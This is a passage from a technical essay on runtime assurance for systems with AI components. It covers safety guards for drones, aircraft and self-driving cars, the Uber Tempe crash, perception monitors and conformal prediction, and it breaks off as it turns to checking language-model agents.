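Corners are not a problem here, because the aircraft travels at most 60 metres after the fix. If it starts more than 60 metres from every wall, it stops before reaching any of them. A fixed-wing aircraft needs a larger margin because it cannot hover. At 20 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, its turning circle has a radius of v²/a = 100 metres, and it would need a margin of 115 metres even in still air.

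The guard does depend on the numbers in the calculation. This is how the required margin changes if one of them is wrong:

| What differs from the assumptions | Margin needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 |
| The position error is 10 metres | 70 |
| The delay is 1 second | 75 |
| The aircraft accelerates at 4 m/s² during the delay | 76 |
| The fallback can brake at only 3 m/s² | 82 |
| The ground speed is 25 m/s | 96 |

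A strong tailwind might increase the speed and weaken the braking at the same time, and together these changes would require 122 metres. Because the network controls the speed, either a conventional limiter has to enforce the speed limit, or the monitor has to use the measured speed and allow for acceleration during the delay.

Some assumptions don't appear in the formula. The guard's map of the fence must be correct, the braking path must be free of obstacles, and the battery must have enough power left for the manoeuvre.

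### Switching, blocking and adjusting

Taking control away from the network is drastic, and two other kinds of guard intervene less. One of them, a shield, checks one action at a time. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes how shields enforce rules written in temporal logic by monitoring or correcting unsafe actions. If an action would lead to a state from which the system can no longer avoid breaking a rule, the shield blocks the action or replaces it. The controller then chooses the next action as usual.

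A control barrier function allows a guard to adjust a command instead of rejecting it. For the multicopter, let s be the spare distance, meaning the distance that would remain if the aircraft braked fully now:

s = d − v²/(2a).

The guard requires that s never shrink too fast for its present size:

ds/dt ≥ −γs.

The engineers choose the constant γ, here 1 per second. With 20 metres to spare, the aircraft may use up at most 20 metres of spare distance per second, and with 10 metres to spare, at most 10. When none is left, the spare distance s must not shrink, so it never falls below zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the guard picks the one closest to the network's own command.

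A multicopter flying towards the fence at 20 metres per second uses up spare distance at 20 metres per second if it holds its speed, at 10 if it brakes at half strength, and not at all if it brakes fully. The next table compares the three kinds of guard at this speed. It leaves out the delay and the position error, so stopping takes 50 metres. The shield chooses once a second whether to accelerate, hold speed or brake, and it accelerates and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

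| Distance to fence (metres) | Switch | Shield | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no intervention | allows every action | no intervention |
| 70 | no intervention | blocks acceleration | prevents acceleration |
| 60 | no intervention | allows only braking | brakes at 2 m/s² or more |
| 50 | brakes at 4 m/s² | allows only braking | brakes at 4 m/s² |

The barrier function acts earlier and more gently than the switch. Hobbs and colleagues describe its adjustments as smooth and "minimally invasive". It requires more mathematics, because engineers must model how each command changes s and show that at least one acceptable command always exists. In this example, full braking is always acceptable. Researchers have also used the method in harder cases, and *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) cites work on geofencing for fixed-wing aircraft.

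All three guards rely on the same recoverable states. An error in the assumed braking power would therefore affect each of them.

### Neural networks on the runway

Several teams have tested guards on systems that taxi an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to steer.

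The aerospace company Collins built one of these guards with support from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without the network. One uses GPS, one detects the centre line with conventional image processing, and one uses inertial sensors. The guard continually selects the monitor with the highest confidence. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and chooses a response, along with proofs that the software is correct.

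The guard can command the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. It predicts where the aircraft would stop, so it can intervene before the aircraft leaves the runway. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary halts.

The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Assured Autonomy, the programme's website. The engineers trained the network badly to produce unsafe behaviour. They trained one version only on morning images and had it taxi at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. In both cases the guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is a fair test of the basic idea, because the guard caught a real weakness of learned components without any information about the training. However, the engineers chose the faults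 themselves, so a few successful runs can't show how often the guard would miss a fault that nobody planned.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a study of the same task in a flight simulator by a team from NASA, Boeing and the contractor KBR. The monitor typically runs once or ten times a second and checks rules written in temporal logic. One rule raises an alarm if the heading is wrong by more than 10 degrees and doesn't return to within 8 degrees in about ten seconds. The wait prevents alarms about brief errors, but the aircraft keeps moving during it. At 5 metres per second, a steady 10-degree error would carry the aircraft almost 9 metres sideways in ten seconds, so the engineers have to include this distance in the guard's margin.

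The researchers also ran simulations from many starting positions to see which limit on the distance from the centre line would be practical. With a limit of 30 feet, almost every run broke the rule, so a guard would have intervened nearly every time. With 40 feet about half the runs succeeded, and with 50 feet they all did. The limit must still reflect the width of the runway, so if 50 feet were unsafe, the engineers would have to improve the network or the controller.

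*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a follow-up study by He and Schumann, adds a second neural network. If the active network performs badly, the guard first tries the other one, and it uses the conventional fallback only if neither is good enough. This may avoid some interruptions, because the two networks do well in different regions. But the simulations that identified those regions can't guarantee that the second network will perform well on a particular day, so the safety argument still has to depend on the conventional fallback.

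The monitor's inputs matter more than the wording of its rules. The signals that He and Schumann use come from the system itself and, as they point out, cannot include the true position. If a monitor checked only the network's estimates, a network that wrongly placed the aircraft on the centre line would pass every check. The Collins monitors avoid this problem by measuring the position independently.

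### A guard in service, and a recent experiment

The best evidence that a guard can work outside a laboratory comes from fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

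Before the system entered service, testers carried out 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's main combat organisation. If those recoveries were representative of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that the system fails less than about once in 560 activations. This is useful evidence, but far too little to show a failure rate as low as one in a million.

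In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system, which it helped develop, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and says it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components in March 2026, so the guard is still in use after more than a decade.

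These figures include only successes, and a full assessment would also need the number of collisions the system failed to prevent and the number of unnecessary recoveries. The argument from recoverable states applies to both human pilots and AI components, but the system's service record comes only from human pilots, who rarely fly at the ground. An AI component might do so more often or in stranger ways.

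Nesti and colleagues tested a guard around neural networks on two laboratory machines in 2025. One was a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that must keep a pole balanced upright. Its motion is simple enough that the engineers could calculate a region from which a conventional controller always restores the balance, and the guard switched to that controller before the pole left the region. Their method can only underestimate the region, so any error makes the guard switch earlier than necessary. The other machine was a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Nobody had equations for every dangerous situation it might meet, so the guard used limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles.

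The researchers report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned components on both machines. The pendulum moves quickly, so it was a good test of whether the guard could react in time on shared hardware. The rover's guard is harder to justify, because the rover's safety depends on the engineers having chosen suitable limits, and no calculation shows that those limits cover every hazard.

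### When no single fallback is safe

Stopping is a good fallback for a multicopter over an empty field, but it may be the wrong response elsewhere. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Circling is a safe fallback for an aircraft only while it has fuel, so something else has to land it before the fuel runs out.

Sometimes the right fallback changes during a manoeuvre. Cofer lists the decision to abandon a take-off as a future test for his team's approach. At low speed the safe response is to brake, but an aircraft that is already going too fast to stop on the remaining runway has to take off. A state is recoverable if at least one of these two manoeuvres would work. If the aircraft can neither stop nor take off at some speed, no guard can help, and the engineers have to rule out that case by requiring a longer runway or a lighter load.

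Even a successful intervention can leave the system unable to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most guards for cars check for collisions and road boundary violations, but not whether the car can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. This limits the car's usefulness rather than its safety, unless safety also depends on completing the mission, as it does for an ambulance.

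### Guards that act too often or too hard

A wide safety margin leaves the AI component less space to work in. In a square field 300 metres across, a 65-metre margin on each side leaves an inner square of 170 metres, or 32% of the area, in which the multicopter can always fly at full speed. At 10 metres per second, the margin is 5 + 5 + 12.5 = 22.5 metres, and the inner square covers 72% of the field. A guard that calculates the margin from the current speed therefore interferes much less than one that always uses the maximum speed.

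Abrupt interventions are another problem. If a guard misjudges an object and makes a self-driving car brake hard, the car behind may run into the self-driving car. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the main controller has to allow for this, and may have to avoid a safe and efficient manoeuvre that would trigger the emergency brakes.

The decision logic can hand over control gradually, and He and Schumann's guard has a "soft" switch for this. But a gradual handover takes time. If the multicopter's braking built up evenly over one second, it would travel about 10 metres further before stopping, and the margin would rise from 65 metres to 75.

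Nuclear power stations use an extra layer instead. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a limitation system that acts before the emergency shutdown and keeps the plant running within safe limits. It handles many disturbances, so the disruptive and expensive shutdown is rarely necessary. For the multicopter, a barrier function could be the extra layer, acting at 90 metres, with an assured switch as the backup at 65.

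An AI component still needs to work well even when it has a guard. If the guard switches to the fallback every hour instead of once every 1,000 hours, the fallback has 1,000 times as many chances to fail. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the guarded controller.

### Guards that set each other off

Control can pass back and forth repeatedly between the guard and the network. The guard stops the multicopter near the fence and hands control back, the network flies toward the fence again, and the cycle repeats. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each works well alone. One remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. For example, the guard could take over at 65 metres from the fence but return control only when the aircraft is more than 90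 metres away. Another remedy, used by He and Schumann, is to add explicit rules against repeated switching.

Two guards on one vehicle may require opposite actions. An aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground could climb into the path of another aircraft, whose own guard then has to react. Even if each guard has a manoeuvre that works for its own hazard, the aircraft needs one that works for both, so engineers have to calculate the recoverable states for the two requirements together. The US Air Force's developers have taken this approach. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that they combined Auto GCAS and a system for avoiding other aircraft into a single system.

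Keeping the system safe is harder when the guards belong to different vehicles. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a distributed version of Simplex in which each vehicle has its own guard, and points out that engineers then have to reason about how the guards interact as well as about each decision. For example, cars that each stop safely for the car in front might together block a fire engine.

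### When the fallback is itself a hazard

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that both the check and the response to it add complexity and may introduce new failures and hazards. They mention dozens of incidents, reported by San Francisco, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A stopped car may satisfy a rule about collisions while making the situation worse for everyone else. A hazard analysis must therefore cover what happens if the fallback acts at the wrong moment or fails to act.

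An attacker could also exploit the fallback. Anyone who could forge the multicopter's position signal could ground it, or make the guard register it as far from the fence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend safety monitors to reduce the trust placed in learned components. They advise designers to weigh the benefits of additional, diverse protection against the added complexity and the additional points open to attack.

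An override is one protection against unwanted interventions. Defence Blog reports that pilots can override Auto GCAS, which makes sense because a pilot may have information the guard lacks. An AI component should not be able to override its guard, since the system's safety would then depend on how well the component used the override. A human operator could have an override, but somebody would then have to justify trusting the operator's judgement in an emergency.

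The guard may also become too complicated to assure. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for the multicopter, because the whole calculation takes a few lines. Fenn and colleagues warn that a simple range check may not be enough for other learned functions, and that each additional check makes the monitor harder to verify.

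### Changing the job so that a simple guard suffices

Engineers can often solve these problems by changing the system's concept of operation, meaning how people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs AI to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles on a public road. If the bus runs on its own isolated track instead, a simpler perception system is enough and a conventional guard becomes practical. They also suggest that "virtual cages", similar to a geofence, could protect people from many kinds of robots.

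The multicopter's operator has similar choices. Limiting the speed to 10 metres per second cuts the margin by about two-thirds. Flying only over empty, closed-off land makes an emergency landing acceptable almost anywhere inside the fence, so the fallback no longer depends on a full battery. Keeping other aircraft out removes the need for a second guard that might conflict with the first.

These changes have drawbacks, since a slow aircraft takes longer to survey a farm, and a separate track is expensive and reaches fewer places. But they replace a difficult question about a neural network with questions about speed limits, fences and land use, which engineers and regulators already know how to answer. The approach stops working when a system must share space with people to be useful, as a car in city traffic must, because its guard may itself need AI to detect people.

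## What if the guard itself needs AI to perceive the world?

A car has no instrument that measures its distance to the nearest person the way a navigation unit measures an aircraft's distance to a fence, so it has to work out what is around it from camera images and other sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby call the result the local model. It represents the current state of the system's surroundings, including the road layout, the traffic signals and the positions of other road users. They distinguish it from the domain model, which represents how those things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake.

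Engineers can often write a domain model by hand and build a conventional guard that uses it to check each planned action. If the AI plans to move into a gap in the next lane, the guard calculates whether the gap is large enough. The guard can calculate correctly and still approve an unsafe move, because the local model may be missing a motorcycle in the gap. On public roads, the local model usually comes from learned perception, which nobody knows how to assure.

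Bloomfield and Rushby call a system unassuredly guarded if its guard depends on AI, typically for perception. The geofenced aircraft, by contrast, is assuredly guarded. Strong claims about a guarded system rely on the possibility that its guard has no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a learned component for a real-world task could be faultless, because its failures are too easy to find.

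Several published guards for cars have this weakness. One of them, REDriver, checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such guards use the same local model as the system they check, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the guard can't protect that pedestrian either.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB (the US National Transportation Safety Board) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's own records. The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the software reported no sensor failures. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

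| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
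| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The repeated reclassification did more harm than any single wrong label. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road. It then either treated her as stationary or assumed she would follow her lane, as most vehicles and bicycles do.

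The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop. It was nearly 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, but the local model then showed a bicycle that would stay in the next lane. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

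The software still didn't brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down for most of the previous five seconds. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

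A guard that checked the car's actions against this local model would have found nothing wrong until the last second and a half. The failure was only partly one of machine learning, because people had designed the rule that discarded the earlier positions. They had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

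Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that Uber fixed the known fault, but one replay of a crash that its engineers had already studied is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual situations.

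### An emergency brake that doesn't need to recognise people

One option is to give the guard a much cruder local model, which conventional software can build. The guard might use radar to detect any large object ahead and brake if a collision is imminent. It wouldn't need to determine whether the object is a person.

The Uber car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched that system off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated how the system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so the real system might have done worse. Volvo's system combined radar with a camera to identify pedestrians, and Bloomfield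 and Rushby note that some systems of this kind use machine learning themselves.

Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and there was no rule for which system's command the brakes should follow if the two conflicted. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed braking priorities with Volvo, so that both systems could run together. A guard added to a finished car may therefore be unusable unless engineers design the two to work together.

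Emergency braking also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and a self-driving car may have accidents of other kinds. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

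Bloomfield and Rushby also give a counterargument. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A small set of simple guards might be enough if engineers can show that the car will always choose the right response. This is easier for braking than for swerving, because before a swerve the guard also has to know that the space beside the car is empty.

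### Boxes around unknown objects

A guard could have its own perception system that is simpler than the main one. The main system needs to know what an object is, and even where a pedestrian is looking, to predict how things will move. The guard could detect only that something is there and surround it with a generous "safety box" that the car must not enter.

Suppose such a guard in the Uber car had assumed that any object can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the woman walked no faster than that, the guard would have treated her as a possible obstacle from the first usable detection, however the software classified her. It would have had to brake when she was 41 metres away, a little over 2 seconds before impact, and the car would have stopped in time.

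But the same rule would make the car brake constantly. A person moving at 2 metres per second can cover about 4 metres in the time the car takes to travel 41 metres, so the car would have to brake for anybody within 4 metres of its path, including people waiting on the pavement. Engineers could reduce false alarms by assuming that people on the pavement stay there, but the guard would then need to recognise people and pavements.

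Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitively plausible that a simpler model is more trustworthy, but think it is hard to give credible assurance of this. The guard must still detect every object that matters. If it has its own sensors, it won't share a fault in the main system's sensors, but the two systems' local models will sometimes differ and cause false alarms. Researchers have shown how to rule these out in some circumstances.

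### Fusing several systems into one model

Engineers can combine several perception systems into one instead of keeping two local models. If the camera misses a pedestrian in poor light, the lidar may still detect them. The Uber car already did this, using a scheme that favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over old ones. Bloomfield and Rushby call that scheme particularly poor and say that better methods are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure them.

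Comparing the systems can also reveal errors, but engineers must decide how much disagreement counts as an error. If the camera places a cyclist at 31 metres and the lidar at 30, both may be working normally. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) makes this point about methods that can provably detect perception faults in certain settings. It proposes designing the controller to tolerate perception errors up to a stated bound and building a monitor that predicts when the errors will exceed it. This gives the engineers a reason for their choice of threshold, although the monitor's prediction can still be wrong.

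### Why diverse systems fail together

The simplest argument for using several systems is that they will rarely all fail at once. If each of two systems misses a pedestrian in one scene in 10,000, multiplying their failure rates suggests that both will miss the same pedestrian in only one scene in 100 million. The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption for conventional software in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs at least two versions failed together, far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the worst cases, eight versions failed at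 once. Although the programmers worked separately, many of them had trouble with the same parts of the problem.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because of glare. Each system misses the pedestrian in one hard scene in ten and never misses in an easy one, so its overall rate is still 10⁻⁴. Even if the two systems fail independently within the hard scenes, both miss in one hard scene in 100, which is 10⁻⁵ of all scenes. This is 1,000 times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. In general, if θ is the chance that a system misses in a particular scene, and θ is the same for both systems, then

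P(both miss) = mean(θ²) = (mean θ)² + variance(θ).

The simple argument leaves out the variance, which is large whenever a few scenes are much harder than the rest.

Knight and Leveson studied programs that people wrote, but trained networks have extra reasons to fail together. Their developers may use the same public datasets. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often have another AI system label the training data because there is so much of it, and two networks trained on the same labels could learn the same mistakes. They also report that some adversarial images disrupt any classifier, which is direct evidence of shared weaknesses. But attackers construct these images deliberately, so they don't show how often two networks fail together on ordinary roads.

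Some scenes are also so unusual that no developer would think to include them in a test set. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have contained a case like the accident in which a pedestrian was thrown under a Cruise robotaxi. They add that difficult cases don't seem to become rarer as developers deal with more of them.

Diversity is still useful. In the calculation above, the second system reduced the rate of missed pedestrians tenfold, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members. But it is hard to show how large the benefit is for a particular car. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence, but that demonstrating it to a high standard is infeasible for the same reason testing is.

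### Prediction errors as a check on the model

Most perception systems work from the sensor data towards the objects that caused it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the opposite direction, which is how many scientists believe human perception works. The system uses its local model to predict what the sensors will detect next, compares the prediction with the actual data, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. This prediction error gives continuous feedback on the model's accuracy.

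While the errors are small, a fast process keeps the model up to date. A large error, or "surprise", activates a slower process that looks for an explanation. Suppose a vehicle that the system has been tracking disappears. The slower process might infer that a white truck, hard to distinguish from the clouds behind it, is blocking the view. It would add the truck to the local model so that the fast process looks for it. The car could also change lanes as a precaution. A Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020 inspired this example.

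The method might have helped in Tempe. The Uber software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, that prediction would have been wrong by 1.4 metres after one second, far more than a lidar's measurement error could explain. The software had the data to detect this, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

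However, a small prediction error shows only that the model matches the sensor readings. If the system mistakes a person standing at the kerb for a post, its prediction that the post won't move will be right until the person steps into the road. The predictions also depend on learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore claim only modest confidence in this design and regard it as one layer of protection above a conventional guard.

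### A different guard for each kind of road

An operational design domain is the stated conditions in which a system is allowed to operate. Restricting it can make perception easier, for example by keeping a car on motorways, where pedestrians are rare. Uber's software could drive only on routes that the company had mapped, but this didn't keep jaywalkers off them. The operator was responsible for enforcing some other limits, such as avoiding heavy rain.

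Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", each narrow enough for one conventional guard to handle well. In dense traffic, the guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed in response. Each guard should cause fewer false alarms and intervene less abruptly than a single guard for all roads.

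The weak point is the detector that chooses between the guards. If a queue forms suddenly on a motorway and the detector misses it, the car will have the wrong guard when the guard matters most. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is rather simple and might not need AI. This is plausible for detecting the type of road, which a map can supply, but less plausible for detecting conditions that change within seconds.

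### Eight architectures compared

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange these ideas into eight architectures. In all of them, AI builds the main local model and chooses the actions. An "action guard" is a conventional program that checks those actions against a local model that AI built. A "backup guard" uses no AI.

| | Added to the AI | What engineers can assure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing, however well the system usually behaves |
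| 2 | Backup guard | Protection from the hazards that the backup guard can detect and handle |
| 3 | Action guard using the main local model | The guard's calculations, but not the safety of the system, because the model may be wrong |
| 4 | Backup guard, and action guard using the main local model | The same protection as the backup guard alone; the action guard should make its interventions rarer |
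| 5 | Action guard with its own AI perception and local model | No more than with a shared model, unless something compares the two models |
| 6 | Action guard using one model built by diverse AI systems | Weak assurance of the whole system, based on diversity |
| 7 | Backup guard, and action guard using one model built by diverse AI systems | The backup guard's protection, with some assurance that it will rarely have to act |
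| 8 | Several backup guards chosen by an assured detector, and action guard using one model built by diverse AI systems | Protection from the backup guard suited to the present conditions, with fewer and gentler interventions |

Strong assurance is possible only in the four architectures with a backup guard. The other layers can make the car safer and more pleasant to ride in, but they count in the assurance case only as evidence that the backup guard won't have to intervene too often. For example, the main system might classify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The backup guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A middle layer that also treats the box as an unknown obstruction could change lanes early enough to avoid the emergency.

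In a city, a car's backup guard protects people only from the hazards it can detect without AI, and nobody has shown that those include all the serious ones.

### Monitors that judge the network

Other monitors examine the perception network instead of the road and try to detect when its output is likely to be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that these methods have to be indirect because nobody can supply the right answer during operation. The monitor must either compare the output with another source or look for signs of trouble in the network's decision process.

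A perfect monitor of this kind would be as hard to build as perfect perception. Suppose a network answers only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a monitor flags every wrong answer and no correct ones. Reversing each flagged answer would then give perfect pedestrian detection. A monitor can still be useful if it catches many of the errors, but whether it does depends on which signs of error it checks for.

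The simplest sign is the network's own confidence, but networks can be confidently wrong. *TRIM* (2026) points out that confidence is especially unhelpful when a detector misses an object, because there may be no detection to score. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) also focuses on missed objects.

#### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs that differ from the training data. It might measure how far the network's internal values are from those it produced in training, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. The assumption is that the network works well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that both parts of this assumption can be false.

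They illustrate the problem with a network that sorts small images into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. As they make the images brighter, its accuracy falls:

| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 37.9% |

These figures don't show where "unfamiliar" begins. A detector that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. Even at factor 4, the network recognises one of the cats. A detector that accepted every original image would let through the 6.3% that the network gets wrong, including a frog that it classifies as a ship. In a car, rejected correct answers would cause needless stops, and accepted errors could kill someone.

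Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the right one, the monitor should accept the inputs in

D = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

and reject all others. This set depends on the particular network, so retraining the network changes the task of the monitor as well.

To find out whether the distinction matters in practice, they tested six monitors on two types of network, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images. These included unknown classes, adversarial images, and images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation. They found that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and did not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. They also found that monitors improve when developers leave out the training images that the network gets wrong. *Can we Defend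 Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, also judges monitors by the errors they reject.

An out-of-distribution detector doesn't guarantee that the outputs it accepts are correct. Engineers can measure how many errors it catches in a test, but they have to assume that future errors will resemble those in the test.

#### Patterns inside the network

Activation-pattern monitors, such as the one by Wu and colleagues that compares a network's internal values with recorded ranges, have a similar limit. Their method of recording the ranges shows why. Take an example with two internal values, for which five training images produced these pairs:

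(1, 6), (2, 9), (3, 8), (7, 1), (9, 2).

The smallest box around all five points runs from 1 to 9 in both values. A new image that produces (8, 8) falls inside this box, although no training image produced a point close to it. Wu and colleagues first group nearby points and then draw a box around each group. This gives two small boxes, one around the first three points and one around the last two. Together they cover only an eighth of the large box's area, and the new image falls outside both.

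The monitor can be fast because checking an image takes only two comparisons for each internal value. It guarantees that every accepted image produced values inside a box recorded from correct answers. Concluding that the new answer is also correct requires assuming that internal values similar to those recorded from correct answers also lead to correct answers. Smaller boxes make that assumption safer but reject more correct answers.

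According to *TRIM*, researchers have found that the early layers of a lidar-based detector's network give a monitor more information about errors than the final layers do. The early layers keep more spatial detail, which suits the sparse points that lidar produces.

#### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a real mathematical guarantee, and it treats the network as a black box. Suppose engineers have 999 scenes in which they know a pedestrian's true position. They proceed as follows:

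1. For each scene, they measure the distance between the true position and the network's estimate.
2. They sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th, which might be 1.8 metres.
3. In operation, the guard assumes that the pedestrian may be anywhere within 1.8 metres of the network's estimate.

If the new scene comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th of the recorded errors. For n scenes and a permitted error rate α, the engineers take the error in position

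k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The guard can then add this error to its safety margin, much as the multicopter's guard added the error of its navigation unit.

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new scene and the recorded ones is equally likely. A snowstorm breaks this assumption if the recorded scenes contain no snow. Engineers could add an out-of-distribution detector to look for such changes, but the guarantee would then depend on the detector.

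Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over all scenes. If 5% of the scenes are at night, the bound could hold in every daytime scene but only 80% of night scenes. Researchers have developed bounds that vary with the state of the system, and Zheng and colleagues suggest including them in the contracts for perception components. Such bounds can reduce the problem for differences that engineers know about and can measure.

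The rates are also far from what critical systems need. In a car that updates its local model ten times a second, the error would exceed a 99% bound about once every ten seconds, although many of these errors would be brief and harmless. To get a finite bound that fails only once in a million scenes, engineers would need at least 999,999 scenes with known positions. This version of the method also bounds only the error of an estimate, so it doesn't help when the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

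When any kind of monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a safe response that doesn't depend on the perception system in doubt. At 20 metres per second, it can't safely stop without checking what is behind it, or pull over without checking that the way is clear. Engineers can have the car slow down as soon as its perception becomes doubtful, or they can keep a separate sensor for the fallback, though that sensor and its software also need assurance.

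## Can runtime verification assure language models and software agents?

A car's guard has to infer from sensor data whether somebody is in the road. A guard for a software agent (a language model that can use tools such as email or a payment system) can read the agent's requests directly, because each one is text containing the tool's name and exact arguments, such as a payment of €500 to a particular account. The guard may still be unable to decide whether to allow the payment, because that depends on how precisely somebody can define an acceptable result. The standard for a mathematical proof is exact, and a company may have written rules for payments, but there is often no rule that a machine can apply to a paragraph of advice.

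### Outputs that a conventional tool can check

AI systems can produce plans, schedules, program code and other designs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if conventionally engineered and assured tools can verify such a design, it doesn't matter how the AI system arrived at it. The checking tool is then the guard, and the AI component can remain a black box.

Suppose somebody asks a language model for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The list is never empty, and the specification has two conditions:

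1. The result is one of the numbers in the list.
2. No number in the list is larger than the result.

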